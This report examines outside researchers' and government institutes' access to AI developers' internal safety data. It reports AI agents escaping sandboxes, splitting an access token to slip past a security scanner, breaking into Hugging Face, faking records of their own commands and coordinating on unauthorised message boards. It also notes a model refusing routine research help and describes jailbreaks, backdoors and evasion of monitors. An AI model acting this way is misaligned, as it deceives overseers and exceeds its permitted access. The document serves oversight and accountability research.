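# Independent Researchers' Access to AI Developers' Internal Safety Data, and Closed Partnerships with Government AI Institutes

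## What internal safety data is and who asks to see it

Companies that develop advanced AI models hold most of the evidence about whether those models are safe. They run the tests, keep the training records, watch how the models behave when their own employees use them, and publish part of what they find. Internal safety data is the evidence about a model's risks that the developer has not made public. Academic researchers, specialist testing organisations, government institutes, regulators and legislators all have reasons to want it. Some of them get part of it, mostly under confidentiality agreements, and the terms were still changing in late 2026.

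Internal safety data can show how often a model has acted outside its authorised container, the sealed-off computing environment where it should stay. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, how many times this had happened in the past year with a model in use inside the company. He first wrote on 10 August 2026, after Anthropic had disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic's reply on 24 August contained neither the number nor the logs he had requested, so he wrote again on 2 September. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents, but Casar could not tell which models, period or kinds of test those runs covered.

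Several sets of records would help answer Casar. Monitoring logs could show when a model tried to leave its container, and network logs could show whether any traffic got out. Transcripts that include the model's reasoning would show what instructions it had and how it came to go beyond them. Incident files would show which employees noticed and whom they told. Anthropic holds most of these records. Irregular, an outside testing firm that Casar also asked about, may hold some of the network data, since the three incidents took place in third-party environments. Anthropic told Casar that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour, and he objected, correctly, that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim without the logs. In a later post, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, with criteria for what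 it reports and when.

Developers sometimes publish internal safety data without being asked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how a model built to work alone for long periods misbehaved while employees were using it. The model had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then submitted its code to a public GitHub page. In another case it split an access token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, built a new monitor, and replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the monitor running. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and staff judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Outsiders can check the GitHub episode, because the submission was public and other people copied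 the method. They have only OpenAI's account of the rest, which omits the number of failures, replayed cases and misses.

### The kinds of data

The most basic item is the model itself. Some models are never released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it has no plans to ship. Developers also keep checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early checkpoints before a launch, as well as versions with fewer safeguards. A "helpful-only" model, for example, answers even harmful requests. Testers in biology and cybersecurity want versions with fewer safeguards because when a model refuses a request, they can't tell what it could have done.

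Internal safety data also includes what the model writes. A transcript records the model's actions and their results in a single run. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model produces before it answers or acts, which developers often hide from users or show only in summary. OpenAI let several organisations read it directly because it may be the only place to see sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

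The largest example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, examined the agents' behaviour with help from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of the improvised message board where the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI chose the transcripts. The first batch of about 285 came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and the company did not supply a broader set, covering most of the agents that had used the board, until the investigators' third visit. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of some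 of their own commands.

Training data and reward records can help explain why a model behaves as it does. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and a scoring system rewards some attempts, so the records can show whether training rewarded cheating. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has asked that investigators be able to run automated classifiers over training data to count how often similar incidents happened during training. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover that question. Developers use such records in their own risk assessments. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on evaluating the training environments and monitoring the training data.

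Monitoring logs cover ordinary use as well as tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced that offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, now covered most other internal use of its frontier agents. If that coverage was new, the logs for earlier months may be sparse, and even Anthropic may be unable to answer Casar's question fully. Incident files can also show how staff responded. Casar pointed out that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, and nobody escalated it. The incident at Hugging Face came about six weeks later.

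Companies also write risk memos for their own use. Anthropic has shown METR an internal review of one of its risk assessments, along with results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. Some important information isn't recorded in any file. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, several of whom said that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR was unlikely to have learned this from the transcripts it had, because nearly all of them were from 7 July or later.

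### Who wants the data, and for what

The developer needs the data first, to decide whether a model is fit to use or release and to fix its problems. Independent researchers who have no agreement with the company want it to study how models fail and to check published findings. Third-party evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, are outside organisations that work under an agreement and use the data to assess the developer's models or its claims about them. A few have placed staff inside the company as embedded evaluators. Government AI institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), want to find dangerous capabilities early and keep their governments informed. Regulators use the data more narrowly, to establish whether a company has obeyed the law. The public, along with the legislators and journalists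 who ask on its behalf, wants to know what risks it faces and whether to believe the company's assurances.

These groups get very different portions, from only a model's inputs and outputs (black-box access) to the training data, internal results and staff around it (outside-the-box access). Some of those who get access are not there to check the developer's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says third-party assessors may confirm the developer's own tests, try the model with different methods, or supply expertise and capacity that the developer lacks. The Forum describes this third use as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or providing extra staff in a busy period. When a company announces that outside experts tested a model, it could mean any of the three.

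In a separate brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes formal incident reporting to governments from voluntary briefings, in which a developer tells an agency about a new capability or an early test result on terms that suit both sides. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The companies said they would share more detailed material with "trusted actors", including their home governments.

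In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that developers owe outsiders some assurance even about models they never release, because thieves could steal such a model and it could cause harm from inside the company. METR added that companies need not share everything, since transparency can conflict with security.

### System cards and risk reports

Most of what the public learns comes from two kinds of document, system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the tests, their results and the safeguards. OpenAI's cards also summarise some outside evaluations. A risk report presents the developer's argument about how much risk its models pose.

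Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a broader scope than the company's system cards. It covers the whole company, including models that only employees use, and assesses security controls and other safeguards as well as model capabilities. For each category of catastrophic risk, it describes how harm might occur, what the models can do, what protections are in place, and how much risk remains. The February edition rated the risk of sabotage by an AI model "very low but not negligible". Anthropic planned a new edition every three to six months. The August edition is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), and raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from very low to low.

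These documents are long, but they contain the developer's summary of its evidence. In the February edition, one appendix is only a heading marked redacted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a related document that METR read in full, although the public version lacked five passages.

A summary can leave out information about the data behind it, as a staff survey at Anthropic shows. In February the company had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The central question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The published result was that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

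METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) compares that sentence with the survey behind it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 1% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer, which the system card disclosed, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify. One of them never directly answered the question. The survey therefore showed that 15 people, some of them after a follow-up conversation, put the chance below 50%, but a reader could easily take the published sentence to mean that all 16 had ruled the possibility out. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of such automation. It concluded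 that the evidence in the risk report was inadequate to establish the point.

Descriptions of safeguards have the same weakness. The February edition listed real-time classifiers, which block help with biological weapons, among Anthropic's protections. According to The Next Web, the company disclosed in August that it had run 133 million contractor chats without these classifiers between May 2025 and April 2026. In February, a reader would have needed operating records, not just a description of the classifiers, to know where they were switched on.

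### From the first tests to the access of 2026

Outside testing before release began as a voluntary practice. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, and the leading American developers joined White House commitments that included external red-teaming, in which outside experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a blog about the companies' safety practices, complained that little had followed. METR seemed to have had no special access since Claude 2, and the only recent pre-release testing the blog could find was by UK AISI, which had received Google DeepMind's Gemini models with their safety training intact and without permission to fine-tune them (train them further). The blog argued that red-teaming was no substitute for testing by an evaluation team, because an expert might probe a model for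 ten hours, whereas an evaluation team brings tests that took some 10,000 hours to develop. AI Lab Watch relied on public information, and there may have been more testing than outsiders could see, since OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints ever since GPT-4. By 2026 access was much deeper. METR's *Updates* page lists a three-week attempt to defeat Anthropic's internal agent monitoring, published in March, a similar exercise at OpenAI, published on 22 October, and reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in March, May, October and November.

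## Why developers withhold the data and what other researchers have instead

METR obtained its 2026 access through agreements with the companies. Researchers without such an agreement have only what developers publish, sell or give away, which for the leading American models excludes most of the evidence about safety. Developers have sound reasons to withhold some of that evidence, but most of these reasons apply to particular details, such as the contents of a dataset or the wording of a successful attack. They are much weaker reasons to withhold incident counts, failure rates or test conditions.

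### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their reports of misuse. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, OpenAI scored 35, and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall from 58 probably overstates how much less companies disclose. Only nine of the questions were the same as in 2024, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. In 2024 every company in the index wrote its own report, sometimes publishing facts for the first time to earn points. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public material. Some companies did become less open, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used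 for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Many of the index's questions concern matters such as water use or the company's organisation chart. The companies disclosed little about safety. Four of the 13 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat a risk test. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked, but nobody could repeat those evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. The index covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, so it does not reflect Anthropic's 2026 risk reports.

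### The reasons for secrecy

In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the same index, Anthropic answered 11 of the first 18 questions by saying that the information was proprietary and withheld to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. These questions included the sources of licensed data, the purpose of synthetic data (training material written by a model) and the techniques for cleaning data. The reason is strong for these, because a rival could save months of experiments by copying a recipe that works. Anthropic also remarked that naming its licensed sources would not necessarily make development more responsible. This is a fair point, since a list of publishers is little help in judging whether a model will sabotage its users.

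Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the size of the training data to one significant figure, which Anthropic also withheld and which Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed. IBM showed that such disclosure is possible by answering every question about the resources behind its model, but it put the model's cost at about $10 million and had less to lose than a company competing for the lead. Trade secrecy hardly applies to the number Casar asked Anthropic for, because a rival can't build a better model by learning how often another company's model left its container.

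Other details would help an attacker or someone trying to make a weapon. They include transcripts in which a model without safeguards gives useful answers about pathogens, the exact wording of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), and the known blind spots of a monitor. The pathogen transcripts should stay secret indefinitely because biology can't be patched like software. A blind spot needs to stay secret only until the company has fixed it, and security researchers have long handled this by agreeing a publication date. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026, when it built a new monitor before describing the access-token trick. General descriptions of defences give attackers little help. Eight of the 13 companies told Wan and colleagues how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for not answering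 other questions.

Theft is one reason for secrecy. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without safeguards, so the case for guarding the weights of a dangerous model is very strong. A rival can also train its own model on large quantities of another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies sharing information to detect it. Raw chains of thought are useful training material, so developers have grounds for hiding them from the general public. However, distillation requires a lot of text, and the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI showed METR would be of little use for it. Limiting how much material outsiders see, or requiring them to read it on the company's own machines, addresses most of the concern.

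Developers can't simply hand over logs of ordinary use, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and businesses paste in confidential code. This privacy argument doesn't apply to tests that a company ran on its own model, and it applies only weakly to employees' use of a model at work. Even for customers' conversations, developers can often share totals and categories instead of the text. Wan and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing findings from a million consumer conversations. Readers must trust how the company categorized the conversations unless a vetted outsider checks a sample.

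Legal privilege protects confidential communication between a company and its lawyers, and showing a privileged memo to an outsider can forfeit that protection. This is a good reason to withhold the lawyers' advice about an incident, but a poor one to withhold the log of what happened. A log does not become privileged because a lawyer has read it, and a company can keep the log and the advice in separate documents.

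Liability is a broader reason to withhold data, since almost any record of a known danger could help someone who sues. Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits helps explain why companies publish less about risks than about capabilities, and that copyright cases discourage openness about training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. Companies face a real threat, but the public has little reason to accept it as grounds for secrecy, because the people suing may have been harmed. Legislators could instead bar claimants from using a candid safety report as proof of fault, but still let them prove the underlying facts in other ways.

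Publishing a test can also spoil it. Once the questions are on the web, the next model may train on them, and its score then partly measures memory. This is a strong reason to withhold the live questions and their answers. It doesn't justify withholding the scores, the number of attempts, the tools the model had, or tests the company has retired. It also doesn't explain why companies don't publish how much their tests overlap with their training data, which outsiders need to know to tell whether a test is already spoiled.

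Sharing data takes staff time, though usually little compared with building a model. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to take part in the index, and one declined because its team was too busy to prepare a report. Preparing transcripts for outsiders takes longer than filling in a questionnaire, and the people who can do it are often the ones who do the safety work. A single reporting form, accepted by everyone who asks for data, would reduce the work. But lack of time doesn't justify withholding figures that a company already collects for itself. If Anthropic has never counted its models' escapes, it could disclose that with little effort.

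The remaining motive is fear of bad publicity. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) write in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that few companies help outside experts test their systems, for fear of exposing flaws. This fear could be a motive for withholding any embarrassing record, but it doesn't justify doing so, since outsiders are looking for flaws. It still affects what companies do, because a developer that reports three incidents looks worse than a rival that reports none, even if the rival never checked. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored all ranked in the middle, and the researchers infer that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Requiring every developer to report the same figures would remove much of the reputational penalty for reporting incidents.

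### When rivals and safety researchers want the same fact

Narrower measures, such as redaction, work well when a document's secrets are separate from its safety findings, but they work badly when the two are the same fact, because hiding the secret also hides the finding. The tasks and scoring rules that a company uses in reinforcement learning are among its most valuable property, and they are also the best evidence of whether training rewarded cheating. The same problem arises with figures on how much a company's models speed up its own research. Rivals would learn from them how fast the company is likely to progress, and outsiders need them to judge how close it is to automating AI research.

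A company can publish results computed from its secret data without releasing the data itself. For example, it could report the share of its training tasks in which cheating earned a reward. This works if outsiders know in advance what to ask and trust whoever does the count. A company could also let a reader bound by confidentiality see everything and publish a conclusion. Such a reader can notice things nobody thought to ask about, but the public has to trust that person's judgement, and the reader and the company may disagree over what to redact.

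Neither method helps much with research speed, because the conclusion itself reveals the secret. Delaying publication helps a little, since a six-month-old figure is less useful to a rival, but it is also less useful to anyone judging the present danger. Someone has to weigh the company's loss against the public's gain, and under the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the company does this itself. This is the weakest part of the arrangement, because the company stands to lose from disclosure and outsiders can't see what it is weighing.

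### What a researcher without an agreement can use

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a released model through its public interface (API) and study the replies. This black-box access is enough to find jailbreaks, measure how often a model lies under given conditions, or test a claim about its public behaviour. The main obstacle is cost. In August 2026 OpenAI was offering researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months and only for its publicly available models. It reviewed applications four times a year and especially wanted applicants with little institutional funding. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, describes a similar Anthropic programme that usually gives $1,000, and occasionally more, for work on safety topics Anthropic considers a high priority.

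Fellowships provide much more support than credit grants. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, and for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 Anthropic offered $3,850 a week, mentoring from its researchers and a shared workspace. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing, according to University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, which over four months is about 60 times the usual credit grant. OpenAI's pilot fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and includes a stipend, computing support and mentoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

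The extra money does not come with access to internal safety data. OpenAI states that its fellows "will not have internal system access", and Anthropic's fellows mainly use public APIs and open models. Fellows can still do useful work, and more than 80% of those in earlier Anthropic cohorts produced papers. But they are not well suited to checking the company's claims, because they depend on it for income and mentoring.

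The Future of Life Institute also lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year and may give recipients access to the company's models and research infrastructure. These details come from another organisation's list of grants, so the amount needs confirming. The institute found no grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Researchers usually get deeper access through a testing agreement. Anthropic reserves such access for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and OpenAI for trusted third-party assessments. Exceptions have been rare and made for individual researchers. A July 2025 list by the institute mentions one, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to whom Anthropic gave employee-level access.

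Open-weight models allow far more technical freedom. Researchers can download models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral and run them on their own machines, where they can inspect the internal computations, retrain the model or remove its safeguards. DeepSeek has also released intermediate checkpoints. No company can suspend the researcher's account, which helped make Meta's Llama models popular with testers, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a paper by Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues. Results from an open model may not hold for a closed one that another company trained differently. Open weights also come without the developer's records. Alibaba and DeepSeek both scored zero on the transparency index's questions about monitoring after release.

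Outside researchers can compare published system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews, and catch claims that change from one to the next. But they usually can't repeat the developer's tests, because the developer doesn't release the prompts, the scoring code or the version of the model without safeguards. If they get a different result from the public model, the developer can reply, perhaps correctly, that they tested a different system.

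### The gap between public and internal models

An outsider with only public access can't test an unreleased model. The essay *Model access for third-parties*, written in late June 2026, argues that this gap in access could soon matter much more than it has. Its main concern is that safety researchers who work with weaker models than the companies' own staff will fall behind in whatever work AI can speed up. The author guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones.

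The argument depends on how fast AI is improving. Let U(t) be the factor by which the best model at time t speeds up research. If outsiders lag insiders by d months, the insiders' advantage is U(t) divided by U(t − d). This ratio stays constant if U grows at a steady exponential rate, but increases every year if the growth rate keeps rising.

The essay illustrates this with the author's estimates, which are based on a forecasting model by the group AI Futures. In February 2029, the best internal model speeds up software research 84 times and a model three months older speeds it up 9 times, so insiders have about a ninefold advantage. By May 2029, the figures are 1,700 and 84, and the advantage is about twentyfold. The forecast may be badly wrong, and the author expects the estimates to overstate the gap because outsiders often work in areas where AI helps less than it does in software. The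 argument doesn't depend on these exact numbers, but it does require progress to accelerate in this way.

The author gives five possible causes of the gap in access between AI companies and outsiders, starting with the one expected to matter most. Companies may never release their best models, and Anthropic's "Model 2" is an example. They may also release models late, add safeguards that do not bind their own staff, charge more than outsiders can pay, or keep fine-tuning to themselves. Governments can widen the gap too. Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. One reader objected that companies need to sell better models to keep their revenue growing. The author replied that sales of existing models might be enough for a while, and gave perhaps a 10% chance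 that the generation then arriving would be the last on general sale.

The author expected safeguards to matter little because external safety researchers had not complained about them. Several then complained in the comments. One wrote that safeguards against hacking had become "a huge issue for our control work", which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is untrustworthy. A researcher at the think tank Forethought said that Fable often refused to help with reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. Another commenter had used it for hours on small experimental models with no trouble. A released model may therefore still be partly closed to people studying AI safety, though these anecdotes come from people with a reason to comment and can't establish how common the problem is. An agreement does not always solve it. A commenter answering for Apollo Research said that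 Apollo had no version of Fable without its strict limits on AI research.

Another commenter pointed out that studying a model requires different access from using one. Someone who wants help with coding needs the strongest model available, but someone investigating deception may learn more from a slightly older model if they can retrain it, look at its internal signals or write the opening of its reply. A company worried about releasing its newest system could therefore still help safety research a good deal by giving researchers this kind of access to an older one.

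### Safe harbour

Researchers who have access to a model may be breaking the rules when they test it. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to produce harmful output, which rules out red-teaming. OpenAI tells researchers who receive its credits that its usage policies still apply, and that they can appeal a suspension they believe was a mistake. A researcher can lose an account, and with it an unfinished study, for running the tests the study required. The 2024 safe harbour paper found that Midjourney went further and deterred copyright research by changing its terms to include a warning to users who knowingly infringe: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

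Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven developers and found that none fully protected independent testing. In March 2024 they published an open letter, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, calling for a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue people who test its system in good faith and report flaws responsibly. In the United States, this promise would mainly limit the company's use of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and the section of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. Under the technical one, the company promises not to suspend or slow down the accounts of vetted researchers.

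One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Klyman and colleagues answer that the protection would apply only to people who obey the law and the company's disclosure policy, and that a court could examine this afterwards. This is a good answer for legal protection, because a criminal gains nothing from a promise that does not cover crime. It is a weaker answer for account suspensions, because a company has to decide at once whether to block someone who is asking how to make a nerve agent. For these cases they suggest that credible outside reviewers vet researchers in advance, or at least review suspensions that look unfair. Without outside review, companies pick their own critics. Meta's policy at the time gave the company "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith.

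In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a June 2024 proposal to US policymakers, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted that Congress already encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing comparable for AI safety research. The difference matters because safety flaws can be quite unlike security flaws. A bug that lets someone break into another user's account is a security flaw, but a chatbot that explains how to build a cyberweapon may be working exactly as its software specifies. Most company protections did not cover research into safety flaws of this kind.

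By February 2025 three developers had taken partial steps to protect outside researchers. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise. In response to an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety. Anthropic began paying rewards for jailbreaks that worked across its most dangerous subject areas. Meta's reward scheme now also covers catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Reward schemes encourage people to report flaws but protect only those whose work fits the rules.

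In 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, produced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a set of ready-made terms for developers. A developer that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting parts of its terms of service, agrees not to sue or report the researcher, and promises to confirm that the work was in good faith if someone else sues. The research must aim to avoid harm and serve mainly to make the system or its users safer. Researchers may lose the protection if they demand payment before revealing a flaw or copy the model to build a competitor. The exemption should rule out a ban for breaking the terms, but the statement does not mention account suspensions or set up an outside body to decide disputes.

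CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* names no leading AI developer among the framework's adopters, and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control through their own programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, which for some is only five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers to do no more than is needed to prove a flaw exists, and to notify the company before telling anyone else. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

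## Levels of access and what each can establish

An outsider with an ordinary account and an evaluator with an agreement can both test a model, but they can check very different claims about it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box, grey-box and white-box access differ in how much of the model's inner workings the evaluator can see. Outside-the-box access concerns the material around the model, and an evaluator can have plenty of it without seeing inside the model.

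### Black-box access

An agreement can provide quite extensive black-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to raw chains of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the ability to turn safety filters on or off as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

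Black-box tests are best at disproving safety claims. If a company says its model can't write code to exploit a software flaw, one working exploit refutes the claim. The tests can't establish that no prompt would produce an exploit, because an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were strings of text that look like gibberish. Researchers found them by running a search algorithm on the internals of an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Someone typing prompts by hand would almost certainly have missed them.

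If an evaluator asks a model 500 questions about pathogens and gets nothing useful, the model may still have the knowledge. A filter between the model and the user may have blocked the answers, or better prompts might have drawn them out. The developer may also have known the questions and trained the model to handle those particular ones. Asking the model to explain itself is little help, because the reasons language models give often don't match how they reached an answer.

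*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nevertheless argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the system, works whatever the system's design, and lets an auditor keep asking new questions. Auditors have good reason not to accept documents alone, since a company can sincerely describe a safeguard that doesn't work.

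### Grey-box access

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a company claims that its model almost never agrees to help with a certain kind of attack. If it agrees once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who sees only replies may need thousands of them to measure the rate. An evaluator who also sees the probabilities can calculate from a few queries how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing.

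Many grey-box arrangements also allow fine-tuning, which can test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. They class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, so an evaluator's report should list the techniques used as well as the access label.

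Grey-box access can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, because the evaluator can't know which inputs to examine. Fine-tuning can also give misleading results. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that work, so an evaluator who fails to bring out an ability in a few days may have used the wrong settings. An evaluator who trains the model on too much relevant material may instead teach it the skill that the test was supposed to uncover.

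### White-box access

An evaluator with white-box access can examine a model's weights, its activations (the internal signals it produces as it works) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. Gradients make it much easier to find weaknesses, because an attack program can use them to choose which changes to try. The evaluator can also change the activations and see whether the model then misbehaves.

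Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a chatbot panders to conservative or liberal users. A black-box evaluator can only compare many answers and report that they look the same. A white-box evaluator can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them.

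That conclusion would be wrong if the classifier was too simple to detect the information. A successful classifier can also mislead, because a model may represent a fact without using it. Some claims cannot be checked by inspecting the model at all. The weights do not record whether the company noticed cheating during training and continued anyway, or whether its staff run the model with the safeguards off.

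### Outside-the-box access

Those questions require outside-the-box access: training data, source code, documentation, internal test results and conversations with staff. This access also lets an evaluator test a claim that training did not reward cheating. Dataset audits have found things that developers and other users missed, including child-abuse material in widely used training sets. Internal test results help evaluators avoid repeating the company's work and look for what it left out, and employees can do the same. "They help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

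Documents can't establish what the finished model can do, because nobody can reliably predict that from its training data. Charnock and colleagues point out that even with the full dataset, an evaluator would find it very hard to detect a backdoor using black-box tests. Evaluators can also mistake a policy for a record of what happened, and Anthropic's description of its bioweapon classifiers made that error easy to make.

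### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels for testing dangerous capabilities. They intend the levels to match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box interface, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, control over safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Full activations and gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to the filters |
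| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, company statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on employee access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

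AL1 may suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 a release much more capable than the last. AL3 is for cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation, or where secure tools make white-box access practical. Even AL1 is more access than evaluators had been getting. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which is too short to design new tests or repeat ones that failed. More documents would not have helped much, because the evaluators had little time to read them.

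Charnock and colleagues write that AL2 is "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today." Companies had already allowed outsiders to fine-tune models, change sampling settings and see token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with classifier scores and known vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements can deal with most of the remaining risk.

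This is good evidence that each part of AL2 is feasible, but weaker evidence that a company can provide all of them at once, for every major release, to a nonprofit as well as a government. There is also some risk, since researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. Still, the techniques for AL2 already exist, so the main obstacles are willingness and staff time.

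### The four assurance levels

An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model and still know little about the company that made it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore rate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit of the whole company. They are concerned about "abstraction errors", where an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the overall risk. For example, a company's main product may be well controlled while an internal research model has broader permissions and fewer safeguards. A system that passed an audit in March may get a new tool in April that the audit didn't cover. The public interface may be secure while the servers that hold the weights are not.

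An AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) audit covers one system over a few weeks or months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor tests the model, interviews a few people and mostly takes the company's word for the rest. An auditor at this level could say that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, but could not say whether staff follow the company's written policies.

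An AAL-2 audit takes at least several months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor gets grey-box access, reruns a sample of the company's own tests, reads records of decisions and checks that the audited model is the one in use. This can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

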